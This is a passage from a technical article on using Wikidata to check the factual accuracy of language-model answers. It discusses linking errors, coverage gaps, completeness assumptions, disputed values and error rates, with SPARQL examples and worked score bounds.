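Newer models are much better at this. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) used GPT-5-mini to decide whether a name referred to an item already in their database or to a new one. In hand-checked samples, 94.5% of its matches and 97.5% of its decisions to keep items apart were right. For relations, which correspond to Wikidata's properties, the figures were 89% and 91%. The results may not carry over exactly to Wikidata, since the items came from the researchers' own database, but choosing the property again looks harder than linking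 the name.

None of these studies measured the date step on its own. Working out what "now" or "at the time" refers to in a paragraph is probably harder than comparing two stated dates, which TDBench's checker got right about nine times in ten.

### Why small errors add up

A claim gets a reliable verdict only if every step succeeds. If splitting, linking, choosing the property and finding the date each succeed for 95% of claims, the share that comes through all four is

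$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

so about 19 claims in 100 go wrong before anyone compares a value. The multiplication assumes independence, meaning that a claim that fails at one step is no more likely than any other to fail at the next. If the same difficult claims failed at every step, 95% would come through. If no claim ever failed twice, 80% would. The figure of 81% is therefore close to the worst case.

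The results from Alekseev and colleagues roughly fit the multiplication, although F1 scores aren't probabilities. The whole system scored below the product on QALD-10 and LC-QuAD 2.0, as one would expect, since writing the query adds errors. It scored above the product on RuBQ 2.0, perhaps because an unnecessary property lowers the F1 of the property step but does no harm if the query leaves it out.

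Errors also cluster within a paragraph. If a paragraph is about Cristiano Ronaldo and the checker links "Ronaldo" to the Brazilian player, it will get the birthplace, the move to Madrid and the current club wrong together. This clustering makes scores vary more from one paragraph to the next, though it doesn't change the average. An evaluator who treats every claim as independent will calculate too narrow a margin of error.

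Checker errors affect contradictions most. Suppose a model makes 100 claims that Wikidata covers, 90 of them true, and the checker mishandles 19%. If every mishandled claim is marked as contradicted, about 17 true claims join the ten false ones, and most of the 27 contradictions are checker errors. That share grows as the model becomes more accurate.

*Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2025) reports a small test of 76 facts from GPT-4.1 about Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War. The program marked 26 as contradicted, but 24 of those were linking errors. For example, it looked up the author of *Hamlet* on the Wikidata item for the 1948 film.

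A simple filter can prevent some of this. Alekseev and colleagues reject a query if it fails, returns nothing, or contains no item with any of the chosen properties. The filter caught 61% to 85% of the incorrect queries. In a claim checker, it would turn many false contradictions into "not covered", which is a less harmful mistake. It would have missed the *Hamlet* error, because a film can have a writer too, so a person should still read the contradictions.

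### The share of claims that Wikidata can decide

ClaimVer uses the same three verdicts under the names "attributable", "contradictory" and "extrapolatory". It links the names in a text to Wikidata items and searches for paths of up to three steps between them. A fine-tuned language model then splits the text into claims and judges each one against the facts found. GPT-4 produced the reference verdicts, and the researchers checked them by hand. Of the 1,677 test claims, 316 were attributable and 293 contradictory, so Wikidata was enough to decide 36% of them. That figure is favourable because the researchers kept only texts that mentioned at least two Wikidata items.

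The system marks some claims as supported on too little evidence. It accepts that Crater Lake is the main feature of Crater Lake National Park because Wikidata places the lake in the park. It also accepts that Airbus is based in Blagnac because one Airbus company is in France, another has its headquarters in Toulouse, and Blagnac is in France. These facts don't establish where Airbus is based. The facts in the published examples also have no start or end times, and without them the system could accept that Ronaldo still plays for Manchester United.

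The best model gave the right verdict for 89% of the claims it split as expected, which is about 55% of all the test claims. The true share of correct verdicts is probably higher, since a different split can still lead to a correct verdict.

ClaimVer also gives each text a score between 0 and 1. A supported claim is worth 2 points, a contradicted one −1, and one for which Wikidata has no relevant facts 0. Each claim is weighted by how closely the facts match it. The printed formula sums the points before converting them to the final scale, but the published examples fit an average. If the points are averaged, gaps in Wikidata can lower a text's score. The claim about Crater Lake's location would score 0.87 alone, but the text scores 0.72 because it also mentions the water's deep blue colour, which Wikidata doesn't cover. Reporting the shares of supported, contradicted and uncovered claims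 separately is clearer.

Researchers choose the subjects of the texts in such tests, whereas GPTKB lets the model choose. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about every named thing in its answers, and so on for ten rounds. This produced a database of 101 million facts about 2.9 million subjects. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, repeated this with GPT-4.1, and GPTKB 2.0, whose name matching was mentioned above, came from GPT-5.1.

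| Claims from | What the researchers measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ClaimVer's test texts | Claims that Wikidata could decide | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, four famous topics | Claims confirmed automatically | 47% |
| GPTKB (GPT-4o-mini) | Subjects with a Wikidata item | 37% |
| GPTKB v1.5 (GPT-4.1) | Subjects with a Wikidata item | 43% |
| GPTKB 2.0 (GPT-5.1) | Subjects with a Wikidata item | 63% |

The last three figures are rough upper limits, because a Wikidata item can lack the property needed to check a claim. More than ten of the first GPTKB's 41 facts about Vannevar Bush weren't in Wikidata. That version also had 342,000 facts about historical significance and 24,000 about hobbies, and the researchers found no Wikidata property for either kind.

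Wikidata's coverage falls as the questioning moves away from well-known subjects, and GPTKB 2.0 contains fewer subjects than the others, so the rise from 37% to 63% doesn't mean that newer models keep closer to Wikidata. In the first five rounds with GPT-4o-mini, 78% of subjects had a Wikidata item. Wikidata will therefore look far more complete in a benchmark about famous people than in a check of whatever a model writes about.

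An item missing from Wikidata is also weak evidence that the model invented something. Human checkers could use the web to verify 90.5% of the subjects in GPTKB 2.0 that Wikidata lacked.

Wikidata does suit one common kind of error, where a fact's value is wrong. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined 50 facts from GPTKB v1.5 that they couldn't verify as correct. In 32 of them the value was wrong, often because the model had named something related. For example, it gave William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of an Ohio congressional district. Web checks also found that facts about sport and business were true least often, at 68% and 69%. Values in these areas change often, so Wikidata's dates are useful there.

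### Checking against Wikipedia or the web

Most systems that check long answers compare each claim with text. VeriScore, which Amatya and colleagues used, extracts the verifiable claims and compares each with ten web search results. This avoids the property step and can handle claims such as the one about Ronaldo's discipline, if somebody has written about it.

VeriScore's weakness is that it gives a true claim the same label as a false one when its search finds no support. Among the claims on which both readers agreed in the researchers' audit, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A Wikidata check can distinguish true claims that lack search support from false ones if the claims are linked to the right Wikidata entries.

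Results depend heavily on which text the claims are checked against. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points, and the ranking of the models changed. A difference between a score based on Wikipedia and one based on the web may therefore reflect the difference between the sources.

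Claims checked against text can also be judged true, false or unsettled. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked 20,092 claims from model-written articles against Wikipedia or selected web pages. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims found true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share found false stayed below 2%. Nearly all of the decline came from claims that the evidence couldn't settle. A checker with only two verdicts would have reported a sharp fall in accuracy.

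Wikidata is usually a better source than web search for current office holders, clubs and owners. A query can return the value on an exact date, whereas a web search may return an old article that supports an outdated claim. Wikidata is also good for dates of birth and death. In the test by Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 20 of 21 years of birth or death matched, but none of the nine claims about who had influenced whom matched.

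Text is better than Wikidata for checking claims about reasons, reputations, influence and descriptions, and the open web is better than either Wikipedia or Wikidata for obscure subjects. Text can also be better for recent events, because Wikidata sometimes lags Wikipedia by months or even years, as Zaporojets and colleagues note. For a mixed paragraph such as the biography of Ronaldo, an evaluator can check the claims about his birthplace and clubs against Wikidata and the claim about his discipline with a web search. Any claim that Wikidata contradicts should also go to a web search, because the error may be in the linking or the database.

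## When Wikidata has no value

A checker of long answers can label a claim "not covered" and move on. In a test of short questions, the evaluator has chosen the facts in advance and must decide how to score those without a reference answer. Dropping them can give a score nearly ten points higher than counting them as errors. To decide, the evaluator needs to know why a value is missing, and an empty query result doesn't always show that.

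### Four kinds of gap

When Wikidata has no value for a property, it is usually because nobody has entered one. But an editor can also enter one of two markers in place of a value, "no value" or "unknown value". *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata Cultural Heritage records* (Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues) quotes Wikidata's own example of each. Elizabeth I has "no value" for child (P40), which states that she had no children. Shakespeare has "unknown value" for date of birth (P569), because he certainly had one but no record of it survives. A list may also contain some true values and lack others.

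| What Wikidata holds | Example | Result of a short-form query |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A company with no statement for chief executive | No row |
| "No value" | Elizabeth I's children | No row |
| "Unknown value" | Shakespeare's date of birth | A row with a meaningless placeholder |
| Part of a list | Two of a person's three citizenships | Two ordinary rows |

An empty result can therefore mean that Elizabeth I had no children or that nobody has entered them. The query can't find the marker because Wikidata doesn't store it as a value. It puts the item in a special class instead, and *Wikibase/Indexing/RDF Dump Format* gives every property a class of this kind, with the prefix `wdno:`. A second query checks for it:

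```sparql
ASK { wd:Q7207 a wdno:P40 }
```

Q7207 is Elizabeth I, and the answer is "true". A model asked about her children is therefore right to answer "none" and wrong to name a child.

Checking for a "no value" statement is easy but will seldom find one. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) reports only 20,600 such statements in a database of over 100 million items. Most childless people have no entry for children. Similarly, when a footballer is between clubs, all his listed clubs have end times, so a query for his current club returns nothing, although the correct answer is "none".

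When Wikidata records a value as "unknown value", the query still returns a row, which contains a placeholder. If a script treats the placeholder as a reference answer, every model fails that question. The script can detect placeholders with the function `wikibase:isSomeValue()` and set them aside.

Before dropping such a question, the evaluator should check the statement's qualifiers, because the value may be known. A contributor to *Stop using blank nodes for encoding SomeValue and OWL constraints in WDQS* on Wikimedia Phabricator says editors often use the marker for a person or firm that has no Wikidata item, and add the name as plain text in a "stated as" qualifier (P1932). Another contributor calls the word "unknown" in the interface "a mistake that stuck". In 2020 the marker stood in for 58,000 publishers. An editor could do the same for a newly appointed chief executive, and a query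 could then retrieve the name with `pq:P1932`.

Placeholders also turn up in dates, including about 10,000 end times in the same count. An unknown end time does no harm, since it means that the person has left. An unknown start time is worse, because it breaks the safer query described under "Retrieving the current value". Comparing a placeholder with a date produces an error, and SPARQL drops the row, even if it holds the current chief executive. One more condition keeps it:

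```sparql
FILTER(!BOUND(?start) || wikibase:isSomeValue(?start) || ?start <= NOW())
```

The evaluator should then treat the start time as missing and send the question to a person.

Editors sometimes confuse the two markers. *Les amours de Cartouche*, an anonymous 18th-century work, has "no value" for its author, which would mean nobody wrote it. A contributor to Wikimedia Phabricator suggested an automatic check for such mistakes, since "no value" makes no sense as a real person's date of birth. In other cases editors use neither marker. About 62,000 works had an ordinary item called "anonymous" as their creator or author, which a script would accept as a name.

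### Three assumptions about what is absent

If Wikidata has no statement that matches the model's answer, whether the answer counts as wrong depends on what the evaluator assumes about missing statements. Let $K$ be the set of statements in Wikidata and $K^*$ the set of all true statements.

The closed-world assumption treats everything absent as false:

$$(s, p, v) \notin K \;\Rightarrow\; (s, p, v) \notin K^*$$

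This is reasonable for a firm's list of its own employees. Razniewski and colleagues also suggest professional sport, where everyone knows who plays in the major leagues.

Nobody expects Wikidata, or most databases of its size, to be complete. They therefore use the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement may be true or false.

The partial completeness assumption lies in between. If an item has at least one value for a property, it has all of them:

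$$\exists v' : (s, p, v') \in K \;\text{ and }\; (s, p, v) \notin K \;\Rightarrow\; (s, p, v) \notin K^*$$

If the item has no value for the property, the assumption has no consequences.

The survey illustrates these assumptions with a small invented database that lists only one citizenship for Marie Curie, Polish. If a model answers that she was an Australian citizen, the answer is wrong under the closed-world assumption and undecided under the open-world assumption. Under partial completeness it is wrong, because the database already lists a citizenship for her. The answer "French" gets the same three verdicts, although Curie really was a French citizen.

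| Wikidata has | Closed world | Open world | Partial completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value | Wrong | Undecided | Undecided |
| Only values that differ from the answer | Wrong | Undecided | Wrong |

Under a strict open-world assumption, an evaluator could hardly ever mark an answer wrong, so the test would be pointless. The closed-world assumption penalizes models for correct answers that editors haven't added to Wikidata. The sensible default is partial completeness, which assumes that if Wikidata has any value for an item's property, it has all of them. This assumes very little when a property can have only one value at a time.

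For other properties, it can fail badly. Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases*, tested it on Wikidata as of December 2015. For most properties that can have several values, they showed crowd workers an item and its recorded values and asked whether four web pages contained any others. They had three workers judge each item and kept only unanimous verdicts.

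| Property | Complete, all sampled people | Complete, people with at least one value |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 36% | 100% |
| Citizenship | 27% | 95% |
| Spouse | 40% | 88% |
| University or school attended | 82% | 80% |
| Child | 54% | 15% |

The middle column shows how often the closed-world assumption was right, and the last column shows how often the partial completeness assumption was right. A person with no children and no entry for children counts as complete, which is why 54% of people were complete for children. The 100% for birthplaces is true by definition, because nobody has two birthplaces.

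The 15% figure for children is unreliable because the published results imply that at most about a dozen of the sampled people had any child in Wikidata. The figures for citizenship and spouse are more reliable because the researchers chose 100 people with a value and 100 without. Wikidata has grown much larger since 2015, so the middle column is out of date, but the order of the properties probably still holds. An evaluator can mark a citizenship as wrong with little risk, but a person should check any child's name that isn't in Wikidata.

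A list that has been in Wikidata for a long time can still be incomplete. Shrinivasan and Razniewski examined edits to footballers' items and found that most were late additions or corrections.

### One answer in Wikidata, several in the world

Recall can measure how complete a database's lists are, as well as a model's. Razniewski and colleagues' example database has two of Marie Curie's 37 awards, the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal, so its recall is 2/37, or 5.4%. If a model is asked to name an award she won, it might well answer with her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which the evaluator would mark wrong because the database doesn't list it.

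The expected loss is easy to calculate under a simple model from *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (2022), a theoretical study of programs that predict missing facts. Each true fact is missing from the database with probability $\beta$. If a language model names a true value with probability $\ell$, and its choice has nothing to do with which values editors have entered, then

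$$\text{expected score} = \ell\,(1 - \beta)$$

A model that is right 80% of the time would score 60% if a quarter of the true values were missing from Wikidata ($\beta = 0.25$). The real loss is probably smaller, because models and editors both favour the best-known values. An evaluator cannot correct the score by dividing it by $1 - \beta$, because nobody knows how many facts are missing, as *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) points out.

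The evaluator can avoid the problem by asking only questions with one true answer. "Who is the company's chief executive?" is safer than "Name a member of its board". If the test needs lists, the evaluator can sometimes use a separate count to check that a list is complete. For example, if an item gives a person's number of children as two and names two, any third name is wrong.

### What evaluators do about missing values

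Most evaluators drop a question when Wikidata has no value for it. Mousavi and colleagues did this by hand for DyKnow, which reduced their 50 countries to 47, their 30 athletes to 28 and their 25 organisations to 23. They lost seven of 105 subjects even though all were prominent, so a test of less famous subjects would probably lose more.

DyKnow also depends on a complete list of former values. If a model names a real former coach whom no editor has added to Wikidata, DyKnow labels the answer "irrelevant" when it should be "outdated". The share of correct answers stays the same, but the model appears to be inventing names when its information is only old.

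Larger benchmarks filter their subjects automatically. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) has models list every fact they can about a subject. It drew subjects at random from Wikipedia's article titles and kept those with an article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten Wikidata statements. A language model then rated each subject from 1 to 5 for how informative, unambiguous and suitable it was, and any rating below 3 excluded it. Sampling continued until 10,000 subjects had passed.

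Their check compares each of the model's statements with Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages, and marks a statement "neutral" if the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. Their precision score is the share of statements that the evidence supports, so a neutral verdict lowers it as much as a contradiction does. GPT-5.4's precision of 67.1% therefore doesn't mean that a third of its statements were false. The researchers also found that 20 pages held only 55% of the information in 50 pages, so checking more pages would probably have settled some of the neutral cases.

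It is better to report the share of undecided claims separately, as *LLMPEDIA* does. *LLMPEDIA* compared its own model-written articles with those in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's model, and found that the share of claims confirmed by Wikipedia was 6.9 percentage points lower for Grokipedia. But 5.8 of those points came from claims that Wikipedia couldn't settle (19.1% for Grokipedia and 13.3% for LLMPEDIA), so the two differed by about one point in false claims.

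Giordano and Razniewski also test the case where the right answer is nothing at all. They made up 100 subjects that don't exist, such as a Dresden underground railway, and counted the facts that models supplied about them. An evaluator could use Wikidata's "no value" statements in much the same way, for example by asking who Elizabeth I's eldest child was. (Such answers can expire too. One of the 100 subjects is the iPhone 19 Pro.)

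### Which subjects drop out

The gaps in Wikidata follow clear patterns, according to *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies of what Wikidata lacks. Dropping the questions it can't answer would therefore do more harm than if the gaps were random.

Regional differences matter most when filtering items by their number of statements. In one study, Western artists typically had four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks had nine times as many as non-Western ones. A ten-statement minimum would exclude a non-Western painter with eight statements but keep a Western counterpart with 32. Ripoll and colleagues attribute this gap to Wikidata itself rather than to the number or importance of the artists.

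Fewer than 22% of Wikidata's items about people are about women, but items about women and men are similar in quality and in how many properties they have. A filter on the number of statements should therefore remove women and men at similar rates. The imbalance is already present when the evaluator draws subjects from Wikidata, and some of it comes from the world or from the sources that editors use. For example, a test about heads of government would have mostly male answers even if Wikidata were perfect.

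Coverage also varies by topic and language. Wikidata's mix of occupations resembles that of the United States, and recent events get more attention, though readers' interests may explain that. According to *GOFAI meets Generative AI*, the property for influence is sparsely filled. Eleven languages account for half of the content, so a value may exist but have no name in many other languages to compare the answer with.

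Fame probably has the largest effect on scores. Galárraga and colleagues found that birthplaces were complete for 90% of people among the 5% of items with the most facts, against 36% overall. The comparison is partly circular, since an item with many facts is more likely to have any given one. The pattern was reversed for schools and universities attended, which were complete for 57% of people in the top group and 82% overall, perhaps because well-documented people have more of them to list.

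Wikidata covers famous subjects more fully, and models also answer questions about them more accurately, so dropping questions for which Wikidata has no value tends to raise the score, as does excluding badly maintained items.

### How far missing values can move a score

Suppose an evaluator chooses 500 facts, each with one true value at a time. Wikidata has no value for 60 of them, and the model's answers match Wikidata on 352 of the other 440.

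| Treatment of the 60 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 352/440 | 80.0% |
| Count them all as wrong | 352/500 | 70.4% |
| Count them all as right | 412/500 | 82.4% |

If the recorded values are right, and the evaluator has compared the answers correctly, the model's true score on the 500 facts must lie between 70.4% and 82.4%. In general, for $N$ facts, $m$ missing values and $C$ matches,

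$$\frac{C}{N} \;\le\; \text{true score} \;\le\; \frac{C + m}{N}$$

The distance between the limits is $m/N$, here 12 percentage points, however good the model is.

Dropping the 60 amounts to assuming that the model would get 80% of them right too. Given the effect of fame, it would probably get fewer of them right.

The evaluator can narrow the range by asking the model the 60 questions anyway. Suppose it answers "I don't know" to 15 of them. Those answers can't be correct, so the upper limit falls to (352 + 45)/500, or 79.4%. The true score must then be lower than the 80.0% obtained by dropping the 60 questions.

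Looking up the missing values elsewhere narrows the range further. If a person finds 40 of the 60 on official websites and the model was right about 22 of those, the limits without counting any refusals become 374/500 (74.8%) and 394/500 (78.8%). With only 60 values missing, looking up all of them would be better still.

These limits don't account for wrong values, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found when auditing questions about obscure subjects, or for incomplete lists. If 20 of the 88 answers marked wrong concerned properties that can have several values, such as citizenship, some of those answers might be true, and the upper limit would rise to 432/500, or 86.4%.

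An evaluator should report the score on the facts that have a value in Wikidata, the number of facts that have none, and the lowest and highest possible scores on all the facts, for example "80.0% of 440 facts; 60 more had no value; between 70.4% and 82.4% of all 500". Readers can then see how much the result depends on the gaps. The evaluator should never report the 70.4% alone, because it counts every gap in Wikidata as the model's mistake.

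Missing values also call for care when comparing models. If a second model matches 330 of the 440 values, it is 22 behind the first. It could still be ahead across all 500 facts, but only if it gets at least 23 more of the 60 facts without a value right than the first model does. That is unlikely for two models of the same kind, but more plausible if one was trained mainly on text from a region that Wikidata covers poorly.

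The evaluator should also give the figures for each region or topic, because an overall range can hide a much wider one. Suppose half of the 500 facts concern Western subjects and half concern others, with most of the gaps among the others:

| Subjects | Facts | No value | Matches | Score on recorded facts | Limits for all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 250 | 10 | 210 | 87.5% | 84.0% to 88.0% |
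| Other | 250 | 50 | 142 | 71.0% | 56.8% to 76.8% |
| All | 500 | 60 | 352 | 80.0% | 70.4% to 82.4% |

Giving the two groups equal weight lowers the overall score from 80.0% to 79.3%. But this correction is reliable only if the missing facts in each group are no harder than the recorded ones. For the subjects outside the West, the model's true score could be anywhere in a 20-point range.

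## Disputed and wrong values

Wikidata may have no value for a fact, several values that contradict each other, or a single value that is false. An evaluator can see when a value is missing, but a single false value is the hardest of the three to catch because the query result looks normal.

### Rival values side by side

Wikidata deliberately allows contradictory values because it records claims from sources, and sources disagree. According to Wikidata's help page for statements, editors may enter several values for one property, as long as each has a source and suitable qualifiers. If editors reach a consensus on a value, they should give it preferred rank. If they don't, they should debate the matter on the item's discussion page instead of repeatedly undoing each other's edits.

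A property can have several values without being disputed. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* distinguishes lists, such as a person's children, from properties that should ideally have one value but may also have others from an earlier time, another perspective or a different method of measurement. Net worth is probably an example of the last kind, since it depends on how someone values the assets. Krenn (2023) reproduces several Wikidata statements of Donald Trump's net worth.

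Besides references and ranks, editors can use qualifiers to record a dispute. "Statement disputed by" (P1310) names a person or organisation that rejects the statement. "Sourcing circumstances" (P1480) can take the value "disputed". According to WikiDP's *disputed*, this value is for cases where the source itself reports that experts disagree, for example about whether Plato wrote a certain work. Editors can also give a reason for a preferred rank (P7451) or a deprecated one (P2241). Wikidata's listed reasons for deprecation include "incorrect value", "election result invalidated" and, for a date of death, "person found to be alive".

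Editors seldom use these tools. In a random sample of about 1.2 million items, Di Pasquale and colleagues found a reason on only 1.2% of the deprecated statements, though the share was 65% for films and recordings. Fewer than 1% of preferred statements had a reason for their rank. Many disputes are probably never recorded in Wikidata. Only 0.4% of its visual artworks have a recorded debate about who made them, compared with 8.5% in the image collection of the RKD, a catalogue of Dutch art. Dutch paintings may be unusually hard to attribute, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

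Some disputes disappear from Wikidata's current data because editors delete the statements they reject. An editor on Wikimedia Phabricator complains that most new users overlook ranks and remove statements they should have deprecated. An evaluator can find deprecated statements with a query but has to search an item's revision history for deleted ones.

### One answer under four rules

The infobox on the Wikimedia Commons page *Crimea* describes the peninsula as disputed between Ukraine (de jure) and Russia (de facto). Further down the page, the Russian text places the Republic of Crimea within Russia, and the German text places it within Ukraine. The OpenStreetMap Foundation faced the same problem and decided to keep Crimea inside both countries' boundaries on its map for the short term. It acknowledged that this might cause problems for people who use the data.

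Suppose Wikidata lists both Ukraine and Russia as Crimea's country with normal rank, and each statement has a "statement disputed by" qualifier naming the other side. A model that has to name Crimea's country answers "Ukraine".

The other two cases come from Di Pasquale and colleagues. Wikidata gives 1504 as the date of Albrecht Dürer's print *The Lamentation*, but with deprecated rank. A model answers "1504". In the table, the item is assumed to have another date as well. For the painting *Madonna with the Blue Diadem*, Wikidata lists Gianfrancesco Penni as the creator with preferred rank and Raphael with normal rank. A model answers "Raphael".

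| Rule | Crimea: "Ukraine" | *The Lamentation*: "1504" | *Madonna*: "Raphael" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rank only | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Any value not deprecated | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Value according to a named source | Depends on the source | Depends on the source | Depends on the source |
| Exclude disputed facts | Not marked | Wrong | Not marked, if any rival value counts as a dispute |

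Accepting only the best-ranked value assumes that editors have agreed and recorded their agreement in the rank. This seems to be true for the *Madonna*. For Crimea, both values tie under the ranks assumed here, so the rule would also count "Russia" as correct. Editors also often fail to agree. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023), a study of Wikidata's discussion pages, found that more than half of the controversial discussions ended without a consensus, although the arguments were mostly peaceful.

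Accepting any value that isn't deprecated assumes that every remaining value is defensible, which can make grading too lenient. According to *What a Publication Tells You* (2022), Wikidata had a statement that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, with a qualifier explaining that the claim comes from a conspiracy theory. If that statement had normal rank, the evaluation would mark a model correct for repeating the theory. The rule also accepts former officeholders as current ones unless the query checks dates.

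Marking against a named source assumes that the source is a suitable authority and that editors cite it. A test that uses resolutions of the UN General Assembly would mark "Ukraine" right, and one that uses Russia's constitution would mark it wrong. The evaluator should therefore put the source into the question, since a model can't guess which authority the test has chosen. In the full form of the query, two more lines keep only the statements that cite a given publication:

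```sparql
?entry prov:wasDerivedFrom ?ref .
?ref pr:P248 wd:SOURCE .
```

This works for a census or an official register, which one bot may have cited on thousands of items. For most other facts the references are too varied, so the query would return very little.

Excluding disputed facts assumes that somebody has marked the disputes. The following condition removes a question if any statement for the property has the qualifier:

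```sparql
FILTER NOT EXISTS {
  wd:ITEM p:PROPERTY ?other .
  ?other pq:P1310 ?opponent .
}
```

Filtering out statements with a qualifier that marks them as disputed would remove Crimea. It would keep the *Madonna* unless one of its two statements has that qualifier, so the evaluator has to decide whether rival values alone make a fact disputed.

Since editors mark so few disputes, an evaluator could also look for them in the edit history. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) does this with controversial Wikipedia articles. It finds edits that changed a word and were then reversed by the next edit, and treats the two words as rival answers. To filter out vandalism, it drops pairs of edits where either editor was anonymous. The same method should work on Wikidata's revision history, where the values are already separate from the surrounding text.

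In a general test, the choice of rule makes little difference. Suppose 12 of 200 questions have rival values, and a model matches Wikidata on 150 of the other 188. On the 12, it gives the best-ranked value five times, another acceptable value four times and something else three times. It scores 77.5% if only the best-ranked value counts, 79.5% if any value that isn't deprecated counts, and 79.8% if the evaluator excludes the 12. In a test about borders or the authorship of paintings, the choice could decide the result. Excluding disputed facts is the safest default for a test of knowledge.

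### When sources disagree about a date

Dates are a good way to find out how often Wikidata is wrong when sources disagree, because a person can usually look up the correct date. Gottschalk and Demidova (2019), in *EventKG*, combined events from Wikidata, Wikipedia and the databases DBpedia and YAGO, as they stood in December 2017. Among the events with a known start time, 93.8% had the same start time in all the sources that gave one.

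Some conflicts were plain mistakes. For example, Wikidata dated Obama's first inauguration to 20 January 2009, but YAGO dated it to 17 July 1981. The researchers wrote a program that chooses between conflicting dates by applying three rules in order. It ignores a date at the beginning or end of a month or year if another date is available, then takes the majority date, then takes the date from the most trusted source, with Wikidata ranked first.

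They tested the program on 100 randomly chosen events for which at least two sources gave different times. Three people looked up the real start and end dates. The published counts cover 96 of the events, or 192 dates:

| Source | Right | Wrong | Missing | Share right of the dates given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventKG's combined dates | 144 | 48 | 0 | 75% |
| Wikidata | 73 | 62 | 57 | 54% |
| YAGO | 41 | 117 | 34 | 26% |
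| English DBpedia | 25 | 9 | 158 | 74% |

The 54% covers only the events that sources disagreed about, so it doesn't measure Wikidata's general accuracy. Sources disagreed on about 6% of events, and 45% of Wikidata's start dates for those events were wrong. If all the undisputed dates were right, then roughly, a little under 3% of Wikidata's start dates for events were wrong. Some of the wrong dates were probably imprecise rather than false, such as a bare year read as 1 January. Gottschalk and Demidova added the precision of each date to a later version.

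The people who checked the dates used Wikipedia in 69% of cases. Much of Wikidata's and DBpedia's content also comes from Wikipedia, so an error in Wikipedia could pass as correct in the test. This also weakens the majority rule, because three databases that copied a date from the same Wikipedia article provide no more evidence than the article itself.

### Plain error

Wikidata has too many statements to check by hand, so studies of the whole database count signs of poor quality. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) counted three kinds of statements: those that editors had permanently deleted, those they had deprecated, and those that broke one of Wikidata's rules about how to use a property. Wikidata had 1.15 billion statements at the time.

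Shenoy and colleagues compared 311 weekly snapshots, beginning with October 2014, to find statements that were deleted and never restored. They found 76.5 million, about 7% of the number then in the database. Many of these deletions did not correct an error. About 28% concerned items that editors had merged with a duplicate, and 61.5% of the deleted dates were replaced by the same date in a different format. They therefore count a replaced statement as poor only if the new value differs substantially from the old one.

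The researchers found 10 million deprecated statements, or 0.9% of all statements. About 90% of them use five properties that editors apply mainly to stars and galaxies, such as distance from Earth, where a newer measurement has replaced an older one. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the count about statements on football clubs or heads of government.

Wikidata's rules, called property constraints, catch a different kind of fault. For instance, only a person, an animal or something similar may have an occupation, and the value must be a job or a position. The table gives the share of statements that broke a rule, for three of the five types of rule in the study:

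| Rule | Mandatory | Normal | Suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item is of the right type | 0.08% | 0.76% | 20.29% |
| The value is of the right type | 0.03% | 0.65% | 1.09% |
| A two-way relation, such as marriage, appears on both items | 0.56% | 1.25% | 6.55% |

A statement can break a rule and still be true. The property "towards" was meant for transport stops, but editors had also used it, sensibly, for the direction of blood flow in a vein. If one person's item names a spouse but the spouse's item doesn't name that person, either the second statement is missing or the first is wrong, and no program can determine which.

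More importantly for an evaluator, a false statement can satisfy every constraint. If an editor enters Benfica as Ronaldo's current club, constraints of these kinds wouldn't catch the error, because the item is a person and the value is a football club. The low violation rates therefore show that most statements follow the constraints, but not how many are true.

A newer count gave a similar result. Di Pasquale and colleagues found that 1.2% of the statements in their random sample were deprecated, though none of these figures is an error rate.

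Checks of individual values suggest an error rate of roughly 3%, both in the hand check of Wu and colleagues' AntiLeakBench and in the estimate from EventKG. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both checks relied largely on Wikipedia. An evaluator could start by assuming a 3% error rate for well-known subjects, but should replace it with a rate measured on the actual test.

### What a reference proves

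A reference should let somebody check a value without trusting the editor, but some kinds don't. Bots often add "imported from Wikimedia project" (P143), which records only that the value came from, for example, the French Wikipedia. An evaluator shouldn't count that as support, because it leads to another page that anyone can edit. A link to a club's announcement or a government's list of ministers is much better.

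A good reference can also stop being reliable if the linked page changes or disappears, or if the publisher withdraws the document. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* describes a study of 1,181 Wikipedia citations of retracted scientific papers. When the citation predated the retraction, editors took a median of 3.68 years to correct it. Editors had added a fifth of the 1,181 after the retraction, without any warning that the paper had been retracted. The study covered Wikipedia, not Wikidata, whose editors have far more statements to maintain.

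For a test of a few hundred facts, the evaluator can open the references. A script can sort the statements into those that link to official sites, those that link to other sites, those imported from Wikipedia and those with no reference, and a person can then read a sample from each group. If the unreferenced values are wrong much more often, the evaluator can drop them or check them all. The person needs to open the linked pages because an editor can attach a real link to a false value.

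### Vandalism and interested parties

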